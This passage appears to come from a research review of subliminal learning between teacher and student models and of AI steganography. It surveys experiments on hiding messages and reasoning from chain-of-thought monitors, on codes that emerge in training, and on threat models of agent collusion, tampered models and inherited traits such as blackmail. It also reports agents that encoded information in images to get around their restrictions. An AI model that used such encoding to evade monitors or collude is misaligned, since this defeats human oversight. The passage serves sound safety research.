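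Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. When they used a steering vector to give the teacher a preference for an animal, the student learned that vector at the layer where they had applied it. The student showed the preference at least as strongly when the teacher's preference came from a prompt, but its activations showed no such vector. They then froze the model and trained only a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers, which failed to pass on the preference.

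Part of the conflict comes from what each group measured. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector they obtained by asking the model to talk about cats and 54 other animals. Blank and colleagues looked for the change that the prompt itself caused while the model was preparing to write numbers. A student could learn that change without much resembling the animal vector. This doesn't explain why the trained vector failed, but Hadley and Gultepe added it at one layer of Gemma or Llama, while a prompt changes every layer, so a single vector may not reproduce the prompt's effect well. The safest reading is that a prompted student learns a change with a large constant part, and that how well a single vector can reproduce the whole change depends on the model and the layer.

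### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile than the first results suggested. They varied the rank, the width of the small matrices that LoRA trains (8 in the earlier example of a 4,096 by 8 matrix). Transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at intermediate ones and faded at high ones. In Qwen2.5, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also saw no effect there.

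Transfer also depended on the system prompt that the student had seen in training. One student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt, 13.0 per cent with no prompt, and 0.9 per cent with a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA weights on and off at individual words. In students trained under the standard Qwen prompt, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else restored very little.

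Two later papers contradict the claim about LoRA. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed on 10,000 examples but worked with more data, up to a million examples for full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. They used plain gradient descent, which had failed for Blank and colleagues. LoRA seems to make the effect easier to produce, perhaps because a small update has less capacity to memorise numbers, so training favours something simple like a steering vector.

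Feng also found a flaw in the data that Blank and colleagues released. Their software used the same random seed for each of roughly 30,000 requests, so the lists were less varied than they should have been. That might help explain why their full fine-tuning failed. Feng's experiments don't overturn the separate finding about dependence on context.

### Why does it take so many numbers?

Feng also tried repeating the 10,000 examples up to 40 times. This helped at high ranks, but never as much as two passes through 25,800 different examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how closely the student's vector came to match it. One student trained only on the numbers the teacher had written, and another trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every position. With the probabilities,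 a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. With only the numbers, the student's vector was still far from matching after tens of thousands of lists.

The first training step was poor and almost the same in both conditions. As in the two-weight example, it pointed towards the teacher's shift multiplied by a matrix like JᵀJ, which exaggerates whatever affects the numbers most. Further steps gradually undo this distortion, but they are slowest in directions that barely affect the numbers. Sampling noise does the most damage in those directions because undoing the distortion magnifies it. New samples can average out the noise, but longer training on the same lists can't. Chen and colleagues found that new answers to old prompts worked as well as new prompts.

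So a few hundred lists are enough in principle to identify the trait, and most of the remaining data only reduces noise. The student in this controlled setting had only one vector to learn, so the number may be different in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Models with different starting weights

The theorem guarantees a step towards the teacher when the student shares its initialisation, but it does not rule out transfer without shared initialisation. Tang and colleagues tested whether such transfer occurs, using families of small models whose training histories are public. They fine-tuned each teacher to favour an animal and had it write lists of numbers. They then counted how many students trained on these lists gave that animal a higher probability than any student trained on neutral numbers did.

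| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
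| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so shared initialisation isn't necessary, but transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing, probably because long training on different text had made the models' weights diverge. The strongest results between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the students' command of language, so they may overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

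Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Cloud's and Schrodi's groups had shuffled numbers across lists generated by larger chat models and lost most of the effect. Number frequencies may therefore matter more in some models than in others.

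Tang and colleagues paired versions of Pythia, saved at different points in its original training, as teacher and student. One version from partway through passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to a copy of itself, but learned little from any teacher. A failed transfer between two copies of a model therefore doesn't show that the model's data are harmless to other students.

### From emerald to green

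A student may also pick up a trait slightly different from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong measured this with a trait-transfer matrix. Each row is a teacher's trait z, each column is a possible answer z′, and each entry is the average change in the log-probability of that answer after training:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q)]

If a teacher that loves emerald doubles the probability that its student answers "green", the matrix entry is log 2, or about 0.69. The diagonal entries measure how well each teacher's trait passes to its own students.

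In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, at least one answer that gained more was related to the trait, as green is to emerald. Early in training the students shifted towards a group of similar answers, and later became more specific. This can happen because a student that matches the teacher on a narrow set of inputs also changes in other ways, as the two-weight example shows.

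The clusters are hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's comparison of the teacher to a random network, in which prompts about lions and tigers need not lead to similar data. In such a network, green would have no special connection to emerald. But accidental links between prompts and numbers could still preserve similarity. If two prompts shift the activations in nearly the same direction, they will shift the numbers in nearly the same way, even if the numbers have nothing to do with colour.

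### What a sound measurement needs

An experimenter who measures only the student's answers after training can easily find transfer that isn't there. The 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 named cats 18.2 per cent of the time after training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers, but it had named them 17.7 per cent of the time before. Even a real increase may come from fine-tuning on numbers in general, so every experiment also needs a student trained on clean data, with the same prompts, amount of text and settings but no trait in the teacher. A trait-transfer matrix adds another check by showing whether the teacher's favourite rose more than other answers did.

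Experimenters should also repeat the experiment, especially the step in which the teacher writes the data. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for that step affected the result much more than the seed for training the student, so training ten students on one set of numbers mostly shows the effect of that set. Experimenters should also test the student under both the system prompt it saw in training and different ones, because the wolf-loving student in Nief's experiment could look either obsessed with wolves or indifferent to them, depending on the prompt.

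Other errors come from how researchers score the answers. A search for "wolf" also counts "wolverine", which wolf-trained students often name. A damaged model may repeat an animal's name everywhere, so it helps to check that the student still writes sensibly and to ask about its least favourite animal. Sampling can also miss a trait the student already has. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was rising from the start.

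### "Imbue your answers"

The system prompt in most of these experiments ends with an instruction such as "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes the owl experiment as asking GPT-4.1 to write numbers and imbue them with a love of owls. On that reading, the teacher could be following an instruction to put a message in the numbers, and the student would be well placed to read it because it is a copy of the teacher. Subliminal learning would then be a kind of steganography.

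A literal attempt to obey would probably look different. A model that wanted to put cats into a list of numbers could write 9 for their nine lives, or 99, 97 and 116, the standard computer codes for the letters of "cat". Blank and colleagues had another model look for such references and removed any list it flagged. Such references would also mean something to other models, yet the remaining numbers passed the trait only to copies of the teacher. The teacher could have used a code that only its copies understand, but the researchers told it to write only numbers, so it could not work one out in writing.

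Removing the instruction gives more direct evidence. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers in which it said that it liked cats, without telling it to pass anything on. Its students named cats 19.2 per cent of the time, well above the original 2.0 per cent but far below the rate for prompted teachers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that others have also found fine-tuned teachers weaker. The gap could mean that the instruction helps, or that a small amount of fine-tuning changes the teacher less than a prompt does. The mechanism looks the same either way, since removing the steering vector from the fine-tuned teacher also stopped the transfer.

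Prompts can also work without the instruction. One of Zhao and Zhong's examples, "My favorite color is emerald," only states a preference. The teachers in Tang's number experiments had no such prompt either. Most of them were versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, which had never been trained to follow instructions. It is hard to believe that they were following one, let alone planning a code.

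Hadley and Gultepe gave their steered teachers no instruction about the preference. They added a vector to the activations and asked for numbers. Gemma's students picked up the preference slightly more readily from these teachers than from prompted ones. If obedience were an important part of the effect, removing the instruction should have weakened it here too.

Random steering vectors are even harder to explain as messages, because they stand for nothing in particular. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with randomly drawn vectors and trained students on the resulting numbers. The students learned these vectors too. Their activations shifted in the teacher's direction, and the students became better at predicting the steered numbers, though they showed no recognisable new trait. It appears that a student picks up any constant change in the teacher, and that the change counts as a trait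 only if it affects behaviour that people care about.

In some of Tang's other experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher wrote none of the text, but its preference still passed to the student. Part of the signal was visible because the probabilities covered animal names as well as other words, and removing the names sharply reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

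Amjith and colleagues told one teacher to fill its answers with love for cats and another to fill them with hatred for cats. Students trained on the second teacher's numbers mostly picked up the idea of cats rather than the hatred. They named cats as an animal they loved 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the first teacher's students and 8 per cent for the original model.

With other traits, the teacher's attitude can sometimes pass to the student as well as the topic. Students of a teacher prompted to love the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for students of a teacher prompted to hate it. For owls, the figures were 9 per cent and 0 per cent. The teacher need not pass on its attitude deliberately, because a prompt about hating crimson changes its activations differently from one about loving it, and those differences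 can also affect the numbers by accident.

Subliminal learning has therefore been a by-product of the teacher's training data in the experiments so far, because the teacher did not need to intend it, although the researchers did. The instruction to imbue the numbers with the trait may still strengthen the effect in large chat models, which follow instructions much better than Pythia. A direct test would change only that sentence of the prompt. One teacher would receive the usual instruction, another none, and a third an instruction to keep its love of cats out of the numbers. If the third teacher's students came to like cats as much as the first's, obedience to the instruction would explain none of the effect.

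## How well can models send hidden messages, and how is that measured?

The small Pythia models in Tang's experiments leaked their favourite animals without any skill at sending hidden messages. Deliberate steganography requires that skill, so if a model lacks it, investigators can rule out planned encoding as the explanation for a strange pattern in its output. The evidence so far shows that models are fairly good at hiding a short message they are given, but mostly bad at hiding their own reasoning.

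### Four abilities

For one copy of a model to secretly pass a password to another, the sender has to hide the password in text that still reads normally, and the receiver has to extract it. If nobody has given them a code, they also have to arrive at the same one independently. Hiding a calculation is different because a single model has to both write and read the code as it works.

A model can seem to have any of these abilities when it doesn't, so each test needs its own baseline. For encoding, the baseline is the chance of getting a digit right by accident, which Karpov estimates at 6 per cent. One correct digit is therefore weak evidence, but four in a row would happen by accident only about once in 80,000 attempts. For decoding, the receiver may be guessing, which a tester can check by changing the hidden message and seeing whether the receiver's answer changes too.

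When two models seem to have agreed on a code, the tester needs to know how often they would have chosen the same one without coordinating, since copies of a model share its habits. It also helps to test whether an outsider can decode the messages, because a code that anyone can read isn't very secret. For encoded reasoning, the tester needs to measure how often the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. If it does just as well that way, the hidden text didn't help.

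### Early tests of message passing

Sumeet Motwani and colleagues studied secret collusion between AI agents in 2024. According to Karpov, they prompted GPT-4 to hide secrets in its text, and at most 26 per cent of the secrets got through. Also in 2024, Yohan Mathew and colleagues got models to hide messages of up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick out one message from a list of 24. An earlier study by Karpov and others reached 32 bits, enough for a list of about four billion, but the sender and receiver had to coordinate beforehand.

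Artur Zolkowski and colleagues tested stronger models in 2025, sometimes giving them a code and sometimes leaving them to find one. The models could pass short messages when prompted to, but there was much less evidence that they could reason in a code. In the best result for coded reasoning, a model kept track of something with two possible states, like a light switch, through a few changes.

### Did the sender fail, or the receiver?

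Most of these studies counted a message as sent if the receiver reproduced it. This score combines the sender's ability to hide messages with the receiver's ability to read them. A pair will score 40 per cent if the sender hides 80 per cent of its messages correctly and the receiver reads half of those, or if the sender hides half correctly and the receiver reads 80 per cent of those.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models hide messages separately from how well they read them. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) wrote 7,200 answers to everyday requests, hiding a message in each according to one of six rules. Each model then tried to read the messages in its own texts, and a program that knew each message checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text.

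In 168 cases, the text contained the message but the receiver missed it. The usual score would have counted these as failures without showing that the sender had hidden the message successfully. The program also missed some messages. One rule explained how to turn the message into digits but not how to put the digits into the text. Gemini recovered 331 of its 400 messages under that rule, even though the program at first found no digits in any of them. After examining the texts, the researchers added six more search methods, which found messages in 706 texts across the whole collection, 675 of them Gemini's. These messages were hidden in patterns that the instructions had not specified.

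Anyone who tries enough ways of reading a text may eventually find a message that isn't there. Tailor and colleagues therefore paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, and the added procedures found none of those messages. The 706 are therefore unlikely to be accidents, but as Tailor and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish intent. A text in which the program finds nothing could also still contain a message in a pattern nobody thought to check.

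Models differed widely in how well they recovered hidden messages. On the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Much of Haiku's difficulty was in finding the hidden symbols. On another set of 72 texts, all written by Gemini, it went from 5 correct messages to 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the symbols. GPT-5.4 mini improved less with the same help, from 16 to 30, but it reconstructed all 72 messages when they gave it the symbols directly.

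In the editing test, the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. Gemini still gave the original message in 44 of them and the edited one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini may have been correcting what looked like a spelling mistake. If so, its answers depended on both the hidden text and which wording was likely, and a score based on the original messages would have overstated its accuracy.

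### Agreeing on a code without being given one

In October 2026, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*) asked Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to draw 50 pictures and hide a given short message in each, without telling it how. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that lists the shapes in a picture, so it controls the size, position and colour of everything in the scene. The researchers then showed each picture, without the SVG text, to Fable in a new session and asked whether it contained a message.

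In *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, Dellinger (2026) reports that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. Chance can't explain those scores, because whole sentences are too hard to guess by luck. But with only 50 pictures, a difference of five is too small to show that Astra is better at reading the messages.

Fable's habits made the task easier, because it used the same kind of code in 33 of the 50 pictures and changed little besides the scenery. Another copy of Fable would tend to think of the same code, so the two copies would hardly need to agree on anything beforehand. But Astra, which comes from a different company, read the pictures at least as well, so the code was easy for any capable model to find. In subliminal learning through numbers, by contrast, the signal strongly affects a copy of the teacher but has almost no effect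 on an unrelated model.

The readers also had a lot of help. Dellinger notes that the researchers told them to look for a hidden message and let them use Python to analyse the pictures. When someone later tried one of the pictures on Fable and Astra, neither model found the message without fairly leading prompts. Fable's codes would probably get past a monitor that had no reason to be suspicious, but fail against one that was looking for hidden messages. The two scores also don't show how often a model would report a message in a picture that had none, which anyone using Astra as a monitor would need to know.

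Codes can also develop between models that interact repeatedly. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of agents came to share a secret through ordinary messages without an agreed code, while other pairs stayed near chance.

### Can a model reason in hidden text?

A finished message can be short, but reasoning takes many steps. A model that could hide all the steps would defeat a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Karpov designed NEST to test whether models can hide all the steps when prompted to.

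Capable models can solve many problems without writing anything, so a test of hidden reasoning has to exclude those problems. Karpov used multi-step arithmetic, chains of additions, linear equations and mazes. He adjusted the difficulty for each model until the model solved about 90 per cent of the problems with ordinary written reasoning and about 30 per cent when it had to answer immediately. He then kept only the problems that the model had solved with written reasoning but failed without it. The model had to solve these while hiding its working in an innocent answer to another question, such as one about remote work.

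Suppose it succeeds. The hidden working may have helped, but so may the extra room to compute that even meaningless filler provides. Karpov therefore also had the model write 400 full stops and then answer, since a row of full stops can't record any intermediate results. An attempt at problem i counted as a success only if it passed four tests at once:

successᵢ = hiddenᵢ ∧ ¬caughtᵢ ∧ ¬directᵢ ∧ ¬fillerᵢ

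Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The model had to get the hidden answer right without the monitor (Claude Sonnet 4.6) noticing anything, and it had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote filler.

Karpov ran the test on five models, with 50 samples for each combination of model and problem type. He left out mazes for two models because no difficulty level met his requirements. In the remaining 18 combinations, the success rate never exceeded 0.11, and in most it was zero. Ordinary written reasoning solved at least 92 per cent of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations.

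Even 0.11 may overstate the models' ability. A model doesn't answer the same way every time, so it can fail a problem with filler and then solve it with hidden reasoning by luck. The opposite would happen equally often, so Karpov also counted the problems on which one method succeeded and the other failed, leaving out the rest because they don't show which method is better. Hidden reasoning won if it gave the right answer without the monitor spotting any open reasoning, and filler did not.

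| Model | Hidden reasoning won | Filler won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 14 |

The counts combine all problem types and difficulty levels. Writing rows of dots helped every model at least as much as hidden reasoning did, and it helped Opus far more. Hidden reasoning beat direct answers in only one of 36 separate comparisons, by nine problems to two. If the two methods worked equally well, a split at least that lopsided in favour of hidden reasoning would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so one such result in 36 is unsurprising.

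The 128 losses don't all reflect a lack of ability. Models sometimes ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning and worked through the problem openly, and sometimes they refused, and both counted against hidden reasoning. The filler condition was also easier in one respect, because the model didn't have to write a sensible answer to another question at the same time. Karpov showed that a prompt could not get useful hidden reasoning out of these models, which is weaker than showing that they could never do it.

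A separate test suggests that combining tasks is the main difficulty. Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of digits to hide in an ordinary answer, without also having to solve a problem. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the shortest sequences. With four digits, it encoded 92 per cent of the individual numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on individual numbers fell to 79 per cent with eight digits and 12 per cent with fifty. Numbers of two or three digits caused many of the errors. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 hid all its eight-digit sequences perfectly, and the monitor detected only about 1 per cent of the texts containing them.

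In the reasoning test, by contrast, no model both solved the hidden problems accurately and reliably avoided detection. The monitor usually caught models that solved a fair share of the hidden problems, and models that escaped it did so because they hadn't done the hidden problem.

Average encoding accuracy rose over successive versions of Claude Opus, from 0.43 for Opus 4 to 0.55 for Opus 4.5. The GPT models showed no such trend, and GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. When a model refuses, its low score is weak evidence of how well it could encode messages if someone trained the refusals away.

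### What prompting leaves out

NEST uses only prompts, so it can't detect abilities that a model would acquire only through training. Its reasoning test also used a single type of code. Karpov had tried five, and most models failed at three of them even when given a ready-made message, but a model might do better with a code it devised itself. He did rerun two of the problem types without giving models the table matching digits to letters, and they still did worse with hidden reasoning than with filler.

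Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested how training affects performance on three tasks. In the first, the model hid values it had been given. In the second, it reasoned in a code that was not disguised as ordinary text. The third and hardest combined the two, requiring the model to reason inside an ordinary-looking answer to an unrelated question.

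One of the problems was a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, the cups move several times, and the model has to identify the cup the ball ends up under. Schulz and colleagues chose it because theory suggests that a language model can't solve a sufficiently long shell game without recording the ball's position along the way. A simple running total doesn't require this, because the model can add it up across many tokens at once without writing down the intermediate values.

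Schulz and colleagues began with prompts and got much the same result as Karpov. None of the eight models they tested did better at the shell game with hidden reasoning than with no reasoning. The first few positions in the hidden text were usually right, but the rest were no better than guesses. The researchers inferred that the models had worked out the early positions internally and then copied them into the code, so the models were only passing a message. They also tried to replicate the small gain that Zolkowski's group had reported and concluded that it probably wasn't hidden reasoning either.

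Models learned to hide values they were given faster than they learned to reason in hidden text. With reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights learned to reason in an obvious code almost immediately and to hide given values within about a hundred steps. When it had to do both at once, it encoded only 69 per cent of the values correctly after 760 steps, on a task where guessing would score 50 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples was more successful. The same model needed 500 steps to learn to hide the given values of a running total and 10,200 to learn to compute the total in hidden text. Among the models that learned hidden reasoning, it took between 2.4 and 20 times as much training as hiding given values. Several others did not learn it in the time allowed.

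Schulz and colleagues suspect that each token requires too much of the model, which must read the last hidden value, update it and encode the result while continuing a sensible sentence about something else. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the one case where hidden reasoning was easy.

In that case the visible task was to pack items of different weights into a bag by trying several combinations and keeping the best. The model can encode information in which combinations it tries, because that choice hardly affects the final answer. GPT-5.5 did this with only a prompt. It tracked a two-state value through 24 changes and gave the right final value 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it wrote no reasoning. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen learned to do it over nine changes within about twenty training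 steps.

That training rewarded every correctly encoded value, which no ordinary developer would do. In a further run, Schulz and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, which is how developers normally train reasoning models. The smaller Qwen learned nothing, but one with 397 billion weights had started using the code and was answering perfectly by step 30. The prompt had described the code, so the model didn't invent it, but rewarding correct answers was enough to make the model use it.

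To test whether the models used their hidden working, the researchers changed one value in it and let the model continue. The change should not have affected a model that was tracking the values internally. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model recovered the true values. Most carried the error forward, and the others produced values that matched neither the original nor the altered version. Schulz and colleagues call this good but inconclusive evidence that the models relied on the hidden working, because the altered text is unlike what the model would normally write.

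The researchers' results are evidence against hidden reasoning in most ordinary text, at least for the models they trained. The results are less reassuring about the strongest models, which the researchers tested only with prompts. In both the prompting and the reinforcement learning experiments, only a more capable model succeeded. Claude models mostly refused to take part, except in the packing task.

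### Codes that nobody asked for

Except for the agents in Dineen's experiments, all the models described so far had a prompt that asked them to encode a message or described a code. Selected encoding, in which training reinforces a code that nobody planned, needs a different experiment, because a code requested in the prompt would be planned.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, made no such request. They rewarded a model for correct answers and penalised it for using certain words in its reasoning:

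r = r_task − p_CoT

The reward r_task depends on whether the answer is right, and the penalty p_CoT grows with the number of forbidden words. The researchers chose words the model would normally need. In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and they penalised "heads" and "tails". A separate penalty for very short answers stopped the model from skipping written reasoning.

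In a successful run, the model replaced the two words with arbitrary letters and went on reasoning as before. To check that it relied on the letters, Skaf and colleagues began its reasoning with one of them, regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55 per cent, roughly what one would expect if the model relied on the letter, since the letter would be wrong about half the time. When they began the reasoning with the same words but without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent.

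The model didn't find the code easily. Only one of three runs in the final coin experiment succeeded within six hours. The researchers had also delayed the penalty until the model had learned the task, because it seemed to find a code more readily from that point.

In another experiment, a model answered questions about what characters in a story thought or believed, and was penalised for using their names. It began to use nicknames and other substitutes, even for names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names rather than a list of replacements. If this generalisation extends further, penalising swearing in a model's reasoning could make the model better at concealing other things. Skaf and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

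Whether these codes are hidden is debatable. The monitor was a program that searched for exact strings, and a person reading the coin model's reasoning would notice the letters and could soon work out what they meant. Skaf and colleagues call this steganography because their monitor missed it. Karpov calls it ciphered reasoning, and Schulz and colleagues call it encoded reasoning that is not disguised as ordinary text. Under any of these labels, it is a clear example of selected encoding, since the letters persisted because the model could use them and the penalty had removed the alternative.

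The work by Mathew's group was closer to true steganography. They prompted models to hide messages. They also put monitored, colluding agents under optimisation pressure, and hidden messages emerged. Motwani's group also obtained new codes through fine-tuning and a simplified form of reinforcement learning.

| Work | Origin of the code |
|---|---|
| Motwani's group, 2024 | Requested in prompts; other codes emerged in training |
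| Mathew's group, 2024 | Requested in prompts; other codes emerged under optimisation pressure |
| Zolkowski's group, 2025 | Requested, with or without a supplied code |
| Skaf and colleagues | Never requested; emerged in training |
| Karpov | Requested and mostly supplied |
| Schulz and colleagues | Requested; sometimes supplied, sometimes designed by the model |
| Kezin and colleagues | Requested, but the model chose the code |

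Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't reliably make it write in code. Karpov mentions that Fabien Roger penalised a small Qwen model for legible reasoning and no cipher appeared. When Anthropic trained models against a monitor in 2025, the main result was gaslighting, in which the model gives readable but misleading reasons.

None of the work in the table found a model using a hidden code without a request or special training. There is at least one report of something similar outside the laboratory. Dellinger writes that in the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around their restrictions.

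### Newer models need new baselines

Karpov's hidden problems were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without written reasoning, but a stronger model might solve many of them immediately. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) describe informal trials in which they gave Astra the raw colour values of a small picture as a list of numbers. They left out the width and height and told the model to use no tools except to read the file. It correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was right again when they changed the width to a less obvious number.

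A few trials with one playing card are weak evidence, but they suggest that Astra can do a surprising amount of reasoning without writing it out. If so, it might solve the old problems while writing an essay that hides nothing, and an evaluator who relied on older models' direct-answer scores would wrongly conclude that the essay contained hidden reasoning. The evaluator would have to find harder problems, as Karpov did for each model, and measure the direct-answer and filler baselines again. A model that can do more reasoning internally also has less need for a code, and its written reasoning may reveal less to a monitor even when nothing is hidden in it.

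## What does each threaten, and can leakage be used on purpose?

Steganography becomes more dangerous as models get better at hiding messages. Leaking a trait takes no skill, so leakage is a risk wherever one model trains on another's output, even if both models are small.

### Who could do harm, and when

Agents that work under a monitor could use hidden messages to collude. Two sales agents from rival companies might hide a price-fixing agreement in polite emails about delivery dates. A single model could also hide its reasoning, working out how to sabotage a task in a chain of thought that looks harmless to the monitor. An attacker could also tamper with a model before a company starts using it. Asked to summarise a contract, the model might write a good summary in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a password, and the attacker would only need to see the summary to get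 it. Lampson's customer faced much the same danger when giving private data to somebody else's program.

Leakage can do harm even when no one intends it. A developer may choose a teacher model for its skill at mathematics without noticing that it flatters users, and its students may then flatter users too. The same can happen when a company uses its current model to write training data for the next one. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes a warning from Cloud and colleagues that a model misaligned at any point in development might pass the misalignment on to later versions through its data, even if developers carefully remove the overt signs.

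| Threat | Sender | Receiver | Payload | When the harm occurs | Ability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding agents | An agent | Another agent | A plan or a secret | While the agents are working | Hiding and reading messages, with a shared code |
| Hidden reasoning | A model | The same model, later in its own text | Steps of a calculation or plan | When the model acts on its conclusion | Solving a problem while hiding the steps |
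| Tampered model | A model that an attacker has altered | The attacker | Private data | When the attacker reads the output | Hiding a message in a code learned in training |
| Flawed teacher | A model with an unnoticed flaw | A student, perhaps at another company | A disposition | After training, when people use the student | Only writing data that a developer wants |
| Inherited disposition | A company's current model | Its next version | A disposition | In the next version, and possibly in later ones | Only writing data that a developer wants |

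Hidden reasoning currently looks the least practical of these threats, since most models fail at it even when researchers give them a code. Tampering with a model is more practical, because models quickly learn to hide values they are given, and the attacker can keep the key.

A monitor that detects a hidden message can stop collusion while it is happening, but a flaw in a teacher model may already have passed to several students by the time anyone notices it. Oskar Hollinsworth of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper by Cloud and colleagues for *Nature*, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

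### Flaws that survive filtering

Such accidents have already happened. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. The model expressed negative emotion, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers compared its training with that of another model, Olmo, and traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written its training data.

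Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, reproduced this kind of inheritance on a small scale. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to sound desperate when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy had it answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, used another model to discard every answer with any trace of negative emotion, and trained a Qwen model on the rest. The student still averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion, higher than a student of a Llama teacher. Stricter filtering discarded 1,988 answers instead of 1,011 but lowered the score only to 0.63. These scores are low, and most of the student's gloomy remarks were mild.

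Two other traits passed on more strongly. A newer Gemma model blackmails someone almost every time in a test scenario that gives it a motive and an opportunity. Training Nvidia's Nemotron on Gemma's answers to the same ordinary prompts raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5 per cent of trials to 26 per cent. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with a better-behaved model's cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. The trait did not pass to a Qwen student.

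The last trait was a habit of denying facts that the Chinese government censors. The teacher, a Qwen model, denied about 44 per cent of the facts in a set of test questions. A small Llama model trained on its answers denied about 35 per cent, up from 1 per cent before training. Filtering out sensitive Chinese topics could do little, because the filter found only four such answers among the 20,000. Conmy had more success adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, which cut the Llama model's denial rate to about 5 per cent.

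### Subtle generalisation

For these three traits, Conmy's teacher and student models came from different families, so subliminal learning, which is weak between unrelated models, is an unlikely explanation. Prose can also carry a trait through faint cues whose meaning doesn't depend on the model.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* shows how faint the cues can be. The paper had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday requests concisely while imbuing the answers with love for Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. A filter removed every answer that matched any of about a hundred patterns for the chosen subject. Another model, given the subject and examples of how Gemma might hint at it, then checked each remaining answer three times. Students from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families still came to favour the subject, and the Qwen and OLMo students were about as susceptible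 as Gemma itself. Students trained on clean answers did not come to favour it.

Some of the cues are recognisable in hindsight. The teacher that loved the UK wrote "A grey, tweed cloak" when asked for a metaphor for winter. Responses in the New York data repeatedly recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. Some students developed a preference for something related to the intended subject instead. Training on the Stalin data often produced a love of Lenin, and training on the Catholic data, after the strictest filtering, produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy.

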